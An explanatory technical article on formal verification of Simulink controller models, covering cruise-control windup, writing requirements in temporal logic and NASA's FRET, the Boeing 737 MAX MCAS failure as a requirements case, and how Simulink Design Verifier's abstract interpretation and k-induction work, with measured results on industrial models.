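# Formal verification in Simulink's model-based design, and how far it carries over to neural network controllers

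## How control software is designed and checked as a block diagram

In model-based design, engineers develop control software by first building an executable model of the controller. They simulate and check the model, then turn it into program code, usually with an automatic code generator. Much of this work happens in Simulink, a MathWorks product, where the model is a block diagram of sums, delays, switches and limits joined by lines that carry signals. In formal verification, a program proves mathematically that the diagram has a stated property for every allowed input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone chose. The method was developed around controllers that engineers design by hand. Neural network controllers, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, are now an alternative for some of the same tasks, and it is not at all clear which parts of the method still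 work on them.

### Controller, plant and feedback

Cruise control, which Chrysler first offered on its Imperial in 1958 according to Caltech's *Cruise control*, is a simple example of a control system. The car is the plant, the physical system under control. The controller is an algorithm that reads the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and adjusts the throttle. The throttle changes the speed, and the speed changes the next throttle setting, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. A throttle setting fixed in advance would work badly, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, because the number of passengers varies, roads have hills and wind, and models of engines and tyres are imprecise. Feedback corrects for much of this by measuring the car's actual speed and adjusting the throttle.

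Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulate a controller of this sort on a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear, with the speed set to 20 m/s (72 km/h):

```
u = 0.5 × (set speed − measured speed) + 0.1 × z
throttle = min(1, max(0, u))
```

Here z is the integral of the speed error, meaning the error added up over time. The second line is a saturation limit, because the throttle cannot open past its maximum. On a level road, the car needs a throttle of about 0.17 to hold its speed. The error is zero at that point, so all of the 0.17 comes from the integral term, which settles at this value without anyone calculating it beforehand. When the slope increases to 4°, the throttle opens almost fully, the speed error stays under 1 m/s, and the car is back at 20 m/s after 20 seconds.

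A 6° hill exposes a fault called windup, which is hard to see in the formula. In Murray and Åström's model, holding 20 m/s there takes about 0.94 of full throttle, so the engine is just strong enough. But the car slows as the hill begins, the throttle reaches its limit, and z keeps growing because the speed is still low. By the time the speed recovers, z is so large that the throttle stays wide open when it should be closing. The usual fix feeds the difference between the limited and unlimited commands back into the integral. With Murray and Åström's settings, if the throttle is at its limit and the car stays 1 m/s slow, the integral term settles at 0.55.

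A computer does all this in steps. It reads the speed at a fixed interval, called the sampling time, computes a command, and holds that command until the next reading. Jackson and Henry's *Orion GN&C Model Based Development* describes the control algorithms of NASA's Orion spacecraft, which run at 40 Hz, or once every 25 milliseconds. At that rate, the cruise controller would add 0.025 times the current error to z at each step, and the throttle would not respond to changes in the car's speed between steps.

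### How Simulink runs the diagram

In Simulink this controller takes about six blocks: a subtraction, an integrator, two gains (multiplications by a constant), a sum and a saturation. Each block has its own equations. MathWorks' *Simulink Simulation* explains that Simulink works through these in a definite order and never solves them as one set for the whole model. An output equation gives the signal leaving a block now, and an update equation gives the value the block stores for the next step. The order matters because the diagram is a loop. Simulink can start at the integrator, whose output depends on a value stored earlier, and follow the loop from there.

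Simulink compiles the diagram before a run, according to MathWorks' *Simulation Phases in Dynamic Systems*. During compilation, it checks that each block can accept the signals connected to it, flattens nested diagrams and sorts the blocks. It then repeatedly computes outputs, computes stored values and moves to the next time step. Blocks with a periodic sampling time run only at the steps that match it.

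The car changes continuously, so Simulink simulates the plant with a solver, a numerical method that approximates the motion in small time steps. This introduces error. In an example from MathWorks, a simple solver integrates a steadily rising signal over ten seconds. The true answer is 50, but the solver gives 60 with a step of 2 seconds and 52.5 with a step of half a second. The solver's error adds to that of the plant's equations, which are themselves an approximation of the car.

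Some of a controller's behavior is not suited to formulas. Cruise control, for example, can be off, on standby or active, and braking has to take it out of the active mode. Engineers draw this kind of logic in Stateflow, a companion language to Simulink, with the modes as states and the permitted changes between them as transitions, each with its condition. MathWorks' *Model Finite State Machines* lists aircraft, cars and robots as typical uses.

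### Where the method came from, and who uses it

Engineers first simulated control systems in textual languages such as SIMNON, from Lund University, and later moved to graphical diagrams, according to *Accelerating the Pace and Scope of Control System Design* by MathWorks' cofounder, Little (2016). The copyright notice in MathWorks' manual *Using Simulink* (2002) starts at 1990. Little writes that industry changed over because written specifications were inexact and nearly always out of date, hand-written code introduced defects, and testing found them late. His company sells the diagramming software, but NASA's history shows the same shift. For the Space Shuttle, guidance engineers wrote their algorithms as pseudocode in documents, which programmers translated by hand, according to NASA's *Applying Model-Based Development to Flight Software* (2015). The space station's guidance code was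 partly hand-written and partly generated from diagrams. For Orion, the plan was to generate all of the guidance algorithm code.

Little describes General Motors models with millions of blocks and a new release every six weeks. He also cites the Joint Strike Fighter, whose flight control code was all generated automatically. NASA's Ames Research Center built the flight software for its lunar probe LADEE from Simulink models. MathWorks' *NASA Ames Research Center Develops Flight Software* adds that NASA's rules required two-way links between requirements, models, tests and results.

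Orion is the best documented of these cases, and Jackson and Henry describe its difficulties openly. By the critical design review for the first test flight, the team had 26 working algorithm units and more than 60,000 lines of generated code. It had also accumulated 155 modelling rules, 68 automatic checks for them, and a good deal of custom tooling, because Simulink "out of the box" was not enough for a project that size. Merging two engineers' changes to one diagram was harder than merging text. The sequencer that switches the guidance system between modes came from a different tool, and programmers wrote part of the mode logic by hand, so a proof about the Simulink diagrams would not have covered those parts. The capsule flew in December 2014, and according to MathWorks' *MATLAB and Simulink Help Power NASA’s Return to Manned Space Flight*, the guidance system navigated successfully from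 launch to landing.

### Four claims that have to hold together

The case for trusting software made this way rests on four claims:

1. The requirements are right, so that a system which meets them does what people need.
2. The model meets the requirements.
3. The code behaves as the model does.
4. The model of the plant and its surroundings is true, or near enough.

The real machine does what it should if all four claims hold. The others cannot make up for one that fails, so we can be no more confident in the overall conclusion than in the weakest claim. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 96%.

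Human review supports the claim that the requirements are right, and early simulation helps reviewers see what a requirement leads to. Little gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight. Its builders reused control software from the Ariane 4, but the new rocket had greater horizontal motion, which made a number overflow. Little calls this a requirements failure that simulation would easily have exposed. Model-based design complicates the review of requirements because the diagram can take their place. Little says that "the model is the spec", and Jackson and Henry count it as a benefit that reviewing working diagrams replaced detailed requirements review. But if the diagram is the only statement of what the software should do, there is nothing to check it against, and the claim that the model meets its requirements becomes empty. The Orion team kept separate written requirements.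 Its formal requirements were often too coarse to test a single unit, so it wrote additional "shall" statements for each unit and derived the tests from those.

Engineers check that the model meets the requirements through simulation, tests on the model, inspection of the diagrams and, in some projects, proof. Jackson and Henry describe the first three but not proof, so citing Orion in support of formal methods calls for caution.

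The claim about the code depends on the code generator and on repeated tests. Orion's engineers treated the diagrams as the source and did not formally inspect the generated code, but they reran every unit test from the model on it. According to NASA project slides, nobody could modify the generated code by hand. The code still did not match the diagram exactly, because the generator removed paths it classified as unreachable and added overflow protection. As a result, tests that exercised the whole model did not always exercise all of the code.

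Measurements support the claim about the plant. MathWorks' *The Orion Spacecraft Is Headed to the Moon* describes a model of the capsule's electrical power system that its makers adjust whenever test data arrive from the real system. Cruise control tolerates some error in the plant model. Caltech's version reaches the set speed within about five seconds across a threefold range of car mass, so misjudging the passengers' weight does little harm. Other environments are harder to model, and Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, list modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main obstacles to verifying robots and other autonomous machines.

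NASA does not rely on one such chain alone to keep a crew safe. NASA's *Avionics and Software* describes a separate backup computer on Orion that runs independently developed software and takes over if all the main flight computers fail.

### Simulation, testing and proof

A simulation runs the model once, from one starting point with one set of inputs. A test is a run of the model or the code with a pass criterion set beforehand. Even thousands of randomised runs cover only a sample of the possible inputs. If the cruise controller reads its speed as a 16-bit number 40 times a second, ten seconds of driving allow 65,536 to the power 400 different sequences of readings, a number with over 1,900 digits.

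A proof covers all of them at once. The saturation formula keeps the throttle command between 0 and 1 for any u, so that property needs no test. Other properties take more work. One is that the integral term alone never exceeds full throttle, which means z must stay at or below 10. Suppose the controller runs at 40 steps a second without the windup cure, and z starts at about 1.69 on a level road. A test that holds the measured speed 1 m/s too low for five seconds passes, but one that holds it there for nine seconds fails, because the 333rd reading takes z past 10. An engineer who ran only the shorter test would miss the fault.

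A prover that can pick any readings can find a shorter counterexample, meaning a specific input sequence that breaks the property: 17 readings of zero speed in a row. No car drops from 20 m/s to a standstill in a fortieth of a second, but a dead speed sensor would produce exactly those readings. The engineer could keep this case or restrict the prover to gradual changes. Either way, the proof then depends on an assumption about the world that the prover cannot check.

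MathWorks has sold Simulink Design Verifier, a prover for Simulink diagrams, since June 2007, when Electronic Design reported its launch in *MathWorks’ Simulink design verifier proves properties for model-based designs* (2007). Its proof engine came from Prover Technology. The tool either proves a property, using methods such as k-induction, which extends a check of a few steps to all time, or returns a counterexample, though on some models it reaches no answer. According to MathWorks' *Get Started with Simulink Design Verifier*, it also looks for errors that can be identified without a stated requirement, such as division by zero and logic that can never run. It also generates tests for parts of a model that existing tests miss, which matters for certification standards.

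### Controllers made of trained numbers

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed operation. This operation is very often ReLU, or max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The speed controller above is a tiny neural network, because its throttle command equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), with u as before. An engineer chose its values of 0.5 and 0.1 and can explain what each one does to the car. A modest network with the same two inputs and two layers of 50 units has 2,751 adjustable numbers. Engineers don't choose these individually, and usually can't tell which of them make the car behave well on a hill.

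Training sets those numbers. In training by examples, a program compares the network's outputs with the actions of an existing controller or a human operator and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the difference. In training by reward, the network steers a simulated plant, a formula scores the result, and the program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers want such controllers partly because a network runs quickly, as a fixed series of multiplications, and can save memory by replacing a very large table, as in experimental versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. They also want them for tasks for which nobody has a control law, such as steering from camera images. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, in which systems built from explicit symbols and rules are often easier to verify and learned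 ones typically scale better.

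## Writing requirements as checkable properties and tracing them to blocks

A prover compares a diagram with a property, and someone has to write the property. The starting point is usually a sentence such as "the autopilot shall disengage within 0.2 s of a sustained sensor fault". It has a number in it and looks precise, but it leaves several things open:

- which sensors it covers, and what counts as a fault
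- how long a fault must last to be sustained
- whether the 0.2 s starts at the first bad reading or once the fault is sustained
- whether the autopilot must still disengage if the fault clears in the meantime
- whether it must then stay off

The word "sustained" is needed because a closing switch can make a voltage bounce before it settles. MathWorks' *Define Formal Requirements with a Duration* explains that engineers often make a controller wait until a reading has persisted, so that it does not react to noise. Only someone who knows the sensor can decide how long the wait should be.

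### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the controller runs at 40 steps a second, like Orion's, and the engineers decide that a fault is sustained after five bad readings in a row. The fifth comes 0.1 s after the first. The 0.2 s starts there and lasts eight steps. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the requirement becomes:

```
G ( H[0,4] fault → F[0,8] off )
```

G means "at every step", H[0,4] means "at this step and the four before it", and F[0,8] means "at some step from now to eight steps ahead". The arrow means "if ... then", and "off" is true when the autopilot is disengaged. Another engineer might just as naturally write:

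```
G ( H[0,12] fault → off )
```

The H[0,12] formula requires the autopilot to be off whenever the last 13 readings were all bad. Thirteen readings span 0.3 s, the sum of the 0.1 s and the 0.2 s. Each of the two formulas allows something the other forbids. If a fault lasts six readings and then clears, an autopilot that stays on violates the F[0,8] formula but satisfies the H[0,12] one. If the fault never clears, an autopilot that switches off for one step in every nine satisfies the F[0,8] formula, because any nine steps in a row include one when it is off. The H[0,12] formula forbids this behavior, which would have the autopilot steering by a broken sensor 89% of the time.

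The engineers probably want the autopilot to go off and stay off until the pilot re-engages it:

```
G ( H[0,4] fault → F[0,8] ( off ∧ (off W reengage) ) )
```

Here ∧ means "and", and "off W reengage" means that the autopilot stays off until the pilot re-engages it, or forever if the pilot never does. The extra "off" is needed because "off W reengage" is true immediately if the pilot presses the re-engage button at that very step. Without the extra "off", such a press would satisfy the formula even if the autopilot were still on.

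### Structured English

The person who knows how long a sensor glitch lasts often cannot read these formulas. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, is meant for that situation. Its users write in a restricted English called FRETISH, in which a sentence has fixed places for the scope, condition, component, timing and response. The autopilot requirement might read:

```
when sustained_fault the autopilot shall within 8 ticks satisfy off
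```

This requirement has no scope, so it applies at all times. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and explains it in words and with a diagram of the time intervals, according to *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022). An engineer who cannot check the formula may still notice that the diagram is wrong. The fixed places also make omissions easier to see. NASA slides on the tool give an example of a question that a vague sentence leaves open: "Instantly, or within a time limit?"

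FRET writes each formula in a future-time form and a past-time form. A running diagram can use stored values but not future ones, so it needs the past-time form. For the F[0,8] formula, that form is false only when the fault had lasted five readings as of eight steps ago and the autopilot has been on ever since.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues look back on four projects in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) and conclude that FRET is well suited to drawing out requirements, understanding them and tracing them to specifications. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) covers an aircraft engine controller whose details an industrial research centre helped supply. *Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller* (2023) describes how engineers at the physics laboratory CERN connected FRET to their own verification tool and tried it on two critical systems. These are users' accounts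 of their own projects, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with engineers working from plain prose. FRET also can't check whether five bad readings is the right number.

### The property inside Simulink

FRET can export a requirement as a contract for a Simulink diagram, which another NASA tool, CoCoSim, then checks. Engineers can also build the property from MathWorks blocks. They add a few delay and logic blocks that read the fault and engagement signals and output "true" as long as the requirement holds. They connect this output to a Proof Objective block and enter "true" as the only acceptable value. The objective fails if the signal takes any other value at any time step, according to MathWorks' *Proof Objective*. The code generator ignores the Proof Objective block, so it adds nothing to the flight software.

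A Requirements Table block does the same job in rows and columns. The H[0,12] formula takes one row:

| Precondition | Duration (s) | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| fault == true | 0.3 | engaged == false |

MathWorks' *Control Requirement Execution by Using Temporal Logic* describes the duration as the time for which the precondition must be true, but its example says "more than 2 seconds", so an engineer would want to test whether the check begins at the 13th or the 14th bad reading.

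Simulink Design Verifier can also analyse the table before anyone connects it to a design. It checks for inconsistency, where the rows give one signal two values at once. If one row turns the autopilot off during a fault and another turns it on when the pilot presses the button, the analysis should find the case in which both happen. It also checks for incompleteness, which MathWorks' *Analyze Requirements Table Blocks for Requirements Specification Problems* defines narrowly as the possibility that some signal ends up without a value. A table can pass that check even though nobody has thought about a sensor that freezes at a plausible reading.

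A first attempt at a property often fails, and it is then not obvious whether to change the design or the property. MathWorks' *Power Window Controller Temporal Properties* gives the example of a car window that must keep going down if the driver presses the down button for less than a second, until it reaches the end or the driver presses up. The prover found a counterexample in which the window was already going down because it had hit an obstacle. After MathWorks fixed that case, the prover found another, in which the driver pressed down while the window was rising. In this design, the window then goes down only while the driver holds the button. MathWorks restricted the property to cases in which the window starts at rest, and the proof succeeded.

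The written requirement contains no such exception. MathWorks found it by studying the model, so the property now describes what the model already did. The exception may be fine, but a driver who taps the button to reverse a rising window might expect it to go all the way down. Someone responsible for the requirement should decide whether to allow the exception, because otherwise the diagram is again being used as its own specification.

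### Assumptions and empty proofs

Some counterexamples rely on invalid inputs. In the seat-belt reminder example in MathWorks' *Prove System-Level Properties Using Verification Model*, the prover disproved a property by starting the ignition key at position 2, which is not a valid position. Engineers exclude such inputs with a Proof Assumption block, which limits a signal to chosen values during the proof. MathWorks' *Proof Assumption* notes that simulation and code generation ignore this block, so it does not stop an excluded value from occurring in a real car.

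The power window proof relies on the assumptions that the window never meets an obstacle and the end of its frame at the same moment, and that a second obstacle never follows within one second of the first. These assumptions concern the physical window, its sensors and the people using it, so someone needs to check them against a real door.

An assumption that is too strong can make a proof worthless. Suppose the autopilot team wants to avoid counterexamples with flickering fault signals, so it assumes that no fault lasts more than four readings. A sustained fault now never occurs in the analysis. All three formulas begin with "if the fault has lasted", so all three are true of any controller, even one with no disengagement logic. Logicians call such a proof vacuous. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no input satisfies them and every property passes. MathWorks' *Prove Model Properties*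 warns that this can invalidate the entire analysis. The tool applies each assumption to every active objective, so an assumption that one engineer adds for one property can make a colleague's proof of another vacuous.

To check for this, the engineer puts a Test Objective block on the "if" part and uses the tool to search for a run that makes it true. If the tool finds one, the proof covers at least one real case. But the proof may still miss the cases that matter most. For example, if the team has assumed that only one sensor fails at a time, the tool will find a run with a sustained fault, but the proof still won't cover a double failure.

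### Links in both directions

Large projects have thousands of requirements and blocks, and engineers record which belong together. In Simulink, each row of a Requirements Table also creates an entry in a requirements editor, as MathWorks' *Use a Requirements Table Block to Create Formal Requirements* explains. FRET lets users link a broad requirement to the narrower ones beneath it, and a narrow requirement can have several parents. The links for a small autopilot might look like this:

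| Requirement | Blocks that meet it |
|---|---|
| Disengage on a sustained sensor fault | fault timer, engagement switch |
| Disengage when the pilot presses the button | engagement switch |
| Sound a warning on disengagement | none |
| none | limit on pitch rate |

Tracing the requirements to blocks shows that no block implements the warning. Tracing in the other direction reveals a pitch-rate limit that no requirement calls for. The limit may be left over from an earlier aircraft, or an engineer may have added it for a good reason without recording it. In that case, the list of requirements is missing an entry. A proof of the other requirements could succeed without revealing either problem.

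A link only records someone's judgement, so its value depends on whether a reviewer can check it. The fault timer's link is easy to check because the block counts to five, the requirement defines "sustained" as five bad readings, and a reviewer can work out what would go wrong without the block. A reviewer cannot do this for one of the 2,751 weights in a small neural network, so engineers have to link requirements to the network as a whole and justify the link in writing.

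### When the requirement itself is wrong: MCAS

A proof can show that a model meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are right or complete. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function, pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, and MCAS was active on both flights.

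KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains why the function existed. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to meet the rules on control forces and to keep the aircraft similar enough to its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training. MCAS was meant to act only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was high. According to KNKT findings that AirInsight quotes, Boeing later extended it from high speeds to low ones and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement.

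On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, a replacement sensor gave an angle of attack about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded to that reading as it would have to a true one. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, describes the behaviour that followed as part of the control law and lists what the redesigned software had to ensure instead:

| What MCAS did | What the FAA later required |
|---|---|
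| It acted on one angle-of-attack sensor | One failed sensor must not set off MCAS |
| After pilots used and released the trim switch, it reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later | MCAS gives a single nose-down command when it activates |
| It moved the stabiliser a fixed amount, whatever its current position | Pilots can still control the aircraft with basic techniques after a false activation |

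A prover would have confirmed that this software satisfied a property such as "if the measured angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, command nose down". If engineers had thought of the FAA's later requirements beforehand, they could have written those as properties too, at least the ones about the sensor and the repeated commands. With the sensor readings left unconstrained, a prover would probably have found counterexamples quickly.

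Boeing considered false activation and rated the hazard as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would respond in time. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions, found that Boeing considered repeated activations no worse than one because it assumed that the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each. In a formal proof, this would be an assumption about the inputs, and it would exclude the sequence in which the stabiliser moves further each time. Boeing had carried over its assumptions about pilots' responses to a faulty sensor from earlier aircraft without formally validating them, and JATR found that adding MCAS made them invalid in some conditions. According to AirlineRatings, which quotes the Indonesian report, because of the "major" rating Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree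 movement or repeated false activations in a simulator.

Traceability was also weak. JATR found that "not all requirements are traceable" and that Boeing kept its assumptions in separate documents, not readily visible to people working on the requirements. The safety analysis covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the aircraft was certified with Revision E, but JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. A link between the requirements and the analysis would have marked the analysis as out of date. That might not have changed the outcome, because Boeing had considered the question and decided that high speed was the critical case.

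Boeing intended every MAX to warn the crew when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. In this case the requirement was right and the product did not meet it, so a proof or a well-chosen test could have caught the error. The crashes also had causes outside the software and its specification. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and the FAA's summary says that a repair shop miscalibrated the replacement sensor without noticing.

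Engineers look for missing requirements mainly by asking what each failure would do to the whole aircraft and its crew. When Boeing and the FAA repeated this analysis after the crashes, they found another possible failure in the flight control computer. It was extremely unlikely, but surviving it would have depended on the pilots reacting quickly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and stops erroneous stabiliser commands.

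## How Design Verifier proves a property, and how often it succeeds

Once engineers have attached a property and its assumptions to a diagram, Simulink Design Verifier attempts the proof automatically, whereas in proof assistants such as Coq a person has to supply the argument. It has two proof engines, according to MathWorks' *Does "Property Proving" feature in Simulink Design Verifier uses Theorem Proving* (2020). The Polyspace engine runs first and uses abstract interpretation to work out what values the signals can take. Prover Plug-In then applies k-induction, which reasons about sequences of steps and usually takes most of the analysis time.

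### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation covers every run of a model at once by following sets of values through the diagram. The simplest sets are ranges. For the cruise controller's throttle limit, the range of u is unlimited, max(0, u) narrows it to 0 and above, and the outer min narrows it to between 0 and 1.

A diagram with memory takes more work, because the values at one step depend on the step before. Take a counter that starts at 0, adds 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 5:

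```
next = 0            if count = 5
next = count + 1    otherwise
```

The property is that the count is never 7. The analysis starts with the range 0 to 0, and after one step the range is 0 to 1. The range grows until it is 0 to 5 and then stops, because 5 leads back to 0 and every smaller count leads to 5 at most. The count is always between 0 and 5, so it is never 7.

This method has two weaknesses. A counter that runs to a million would need a million rounds, so analysers of this type usually jump ahead to a much wider range, and they can't always recover the true limit afterwards. Ranges also lose the connection between signals. If a is between 0 and 1 and b is 1 − a, then a + b is always 1, but the ranges alone allow any total from 0 to 2. MathWorks says its engine computes relations between variables, which should help here, and that the method is good for "range-like properties".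 The autopilot requirement is not a property of this kind, because only a sequence of 13 steps can violate the F[0,8] formula.

### k-induction

k-induction treats the diagram as a machine that moves from state to state. A state consists of every value the diagram stores between steps, such as the contents of its delays and its current mode. Three formulas describe the problem: I(s) is true if the diagram can start in state s, T(s, s′) is true if some input takes it from s to s′ in one step, and P(s) is true if the property holds in s. For a chosen number k, the prover has to establish two things:

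```
Base:  I(s1) ∧ T(s1,s2) ∧ ... ∧ T(s[k−1],s[k])
         →  P(s1) ∧ ... ∧ P(s[k])

Step:  P(s1) ∧ ... ∧ P(s[k]) ∧ T(s1,s2) ∧ ... ∧ T(s[k],s[k+1])
         →  P(s[k+1])
```

The base formula means that the property holds in the first k states of every run. The step formula means that whenever the property holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one. If both are true, the property holds in state k + 1, then k + 2, and so on.

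The prover checks each formula by looking for values that make it false. If it finds such values for the base formula, they are a real counterexample, because they describe a run from a permitted starting state. Values that make the step formula false may not be a real counterexample, because s1 can be any state, including one the diagram never reaches.

For the counter with k = 1, the base formula is true because the count starts at 0. The step formula is false because it requires that no count other than 7 leads to 7, and 6 does. The real counter never reaches 6, but the formula doesn't rule 6 out.

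With k = 2, the base formula covers the counts 0 and 1. A counterexample to the step formula now requires two good counts in a row followed by 7. The count just before 7 has to be 6, and the count before that would have to be 5. But 5 leads to 0, so nothing leads to 6, and the proof succeeds.

Proving that the count is never 1,000 takes k = 995, because the prover can otherwise start at 6 and count up through 994 good states. If the engineer writes "count ≥ 5" instead of "count = 5" in the first line, 6 leads to 0 and the prover can prove both properties with k = 1. The change also makes the product safer, because if a memory error set the counter to 6, it would return to 0 at the next step.

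Basic k-induction cannot prove some true properties, whatever the value of k. Suppose the original counter also has a pause button. A run can then start at 6, pause there for any number of steps, and move to 7 when the button is released. One remedy is to consider only runs in which no state repeats. This misses no violations, because cutting the repeats out of a bad run leaves a shorter bad run. Another is to prove the stronger property that the count never exceeds 5, which needs only k = 1 even with the button. Abstract interpretation finds limits of this kind, which is a good reason to have both engines.

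### How far a search has to go

Provers often check only the base formula, for the largest k that is practical, which is called bounded model checking. It can find faults, but it proves nothing about later steps unless the model has no new states left to visit. The counter is such a model, since it goes through all six of its states in the first five steps. Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and Seceleanu, in *Bounded Invariance Checking of Simulink Models*, looked for such models in two Volvo truck systems.

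*SMT-Based Model Checking of Industrial Simulink Models* (Ishii, Tomita and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that needs a longer search. At each step, a small filter limits its input to between −1 and 1 and adds 0.9 times its previous output. If the input stays at 1, the output goes 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10, 4.69, 5.22. It first exceeds 5 at the seventh step, so a six-step search for outputs above 5 finds no fault. Exceeding 9 takes 22 steps, and exceeding 9.99 takes 66. The output never exceeds 10, and k-induction proves this with k = 1, because if one output is at most 10, the next is at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

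When Ishii and colleagues raised the limit in this model, the time to find the counterexample grew exponentially. A prover may therefore be unable to find a fault that shows up only after a minute of operation (2,400 steps at Orion's 40 steps a second), even if the diagram is small.

### The verdicts

Design Verifier gives each property a verdict. It runs the model on a counterexample before reporting it as confirmed, according to MathWorks' *Understanding Result Approximations*.

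| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The tool proved the property |
| Valid under approximation | It found a proof that simplifications of the model may have affected |
| Falsified | It found a counterexample, and the simulated model breaks the property |
| Falsified – needs simulation | It found a counterexample but did not confirm it, for example because time ran out |
| Undecided with counterexample | It found a counterexample that approximations affected, and simulation did not confirm it |
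| Undecided | It found neither a proof nor a counterexample |

An "undecided" result means the search did not finish, so it is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails. The property could be true but need a larger k to prove, or it could fail at step 500. An engineer who reads the result as "no fault found" is wrongly treating it as a passed test.

### Approximations

Design Verifier simplifies some models before analysing them, and records in its report which simplifications it made. MathWorks' *Approximations During Model Analysis* lists the simplifications it can make.

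Design Verifier's most common approximation probably concerns decimal numbers. A computer stores them in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and rounds after each operation. In some cases, Design Verifier replaces them with exact fractions and ignores both the rounding and the largest value the computer can store. Suppose a timer adds 0.1 at each step and triggers an alarm when it reaches 1. The alarm comes after ten steps in exact arithmetic, but in double-precision arithmetic ten additions give 0.9999999999999999, so it comes one step late. A proof in exact fractions that the alarm always comes by the tenth step would not hold for the software.

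MathWorks gives an example with the constants 1/3 and 2/3, in which the rounding affects whether a switch's control signal is exactly zero. The tool finds a counterexample, but the signal is not zero in simulation, so the verdict is "undecided with counterexample". When an optional further analysis is used to reduce the use of fractions, the tool reports the same property as valid.

Design Verifier also approximates lookup tables, which store an output for each point on a grid of input values. The controller interpolates between these points. With two inputs, the interpolated surface is usually curved, and Design Verifier replaces it with flat planes. If the four corners of a grid square have the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, any single plane is off by at least 0.25 at one or more corners. Two triangles can match all four corners, but they are then off by 0.25 in the middle of the square. The error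 is smaller in a fine table, where neighbouring values are close together. For tables of integers, the tool instead builds a new table with evenly spaced grid points.

A "while" loop repeats an operation until a condition changes. Design Verifier tries to find a fixed upper limit on the number of repetitions. If it can't find one, it sometimes approximates the loop, and any resulting proof is valid only under that approximation.

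Simulation can catch a false counterexample but not a false proof, so "valid under approximation" is less trustworthy than a confirmed "falsified". A sound prover never declares a false property true, and a proof that ignores rounding can't guarantee that. The alternative is to represent every number bit by bit, as Ishii and colleagues did in one version of their tool, but that version scaled about ten times worse than their version with approximations and solved fewer problems.

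### Blocks the tool cannot analyse

Design Verifier cannot analyse every block. MathWorks' *Unsupported Simulink Blocks in Analysis*, which covers the R2026b release, lists every block in the continuous-time library except Descriptor State-Space as unsupported. It also lists random-number sources, some discrete blocks and some kinds of custom code.

When the tool meets such a block, it tries to replace it with a stub, and it rejects the model if it can't. A stub has the inputs and outputs of the original but none of its behaviour, so the prover can assume any output. This makes the stub an over-approximation, because it allows everything the real block can do and many things it can't. A proof that succeeds with the stub therefore also holds for the real block, but a counterexample may rely on an output the real block could never produce. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*,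 Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) replaced a cosine with an arbitrary number between −1 and 1, and their prover returned a counterexample in which the cosine of 0 was 0 instead of 1. A tighter replacement often works better. For a square root, they required only that the output is not negative and that its square equals the input, and this let them prove two more properties of an airspeed monitor.

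The missing continuous-time blocks matter most, because engineers usually build the plant from them. The car in the cruise control example needs a continuous integrator. An engineer who wants a proof can remove the car and let the speed readings take any value. This is enough to prove the throttle limit, but it can't show that the speed stays within 1 m/s of the setting on a 4° hill, because a reading could be 5 m/s below the setting.

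The engineer could instead replace the car with a step-by-step version, in which each new speed is the old speed plus 0.025 times the acceleration. The proof then covers the controller and car together, but the car is only approximated and the formulas get much harder. In practice, most Design Verifier proofs cover the controller's logic, not the closed loop.

### Measurements on industrial models

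The published measurements date from roughly 2017 to 2022, so a current solver may do better on the same problems. Few of the measurements cover Design Verifier itself. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019) report in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* that MathWorks' licence forbids publishing comparisons with its products. They instead used QVTrace, a similar prover from the Canadian company QRA, together with the SMT solver Z3. An SMT solver takes a logical formula that contains arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist.

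The benchmark was eleven Simulink models from an aerospace company, with 92 requirements in total. The company had planted faults in the models, based on mistakes it had seen before, so the number of violations found measures how well the methods detect faults, not how often real controllers break their requirements.

Nejati and colleagues compared proof with an automated search for failing tests. The search scores each run by how close it came to breaking the requirement. If the output has to stay at or below 1, for example, the score is 1 minus the highest output, and a negative score is a violation. The program changes the inputs slightly at random, keeps a change if the score falls, and does this 150 times. Because the changes are random, the researchers repeated the whole search 30 times for each requirement.

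QVTrace proved 41 of the 92 requirements and found violations of 23. It checked another 17 only up to a limited number of steps. It could not check the remaining 11 because it could not translate their model, a complete light aircraft with its autopilot. The search for failing tests found 40 violations, including all 23 that QVTrace found.

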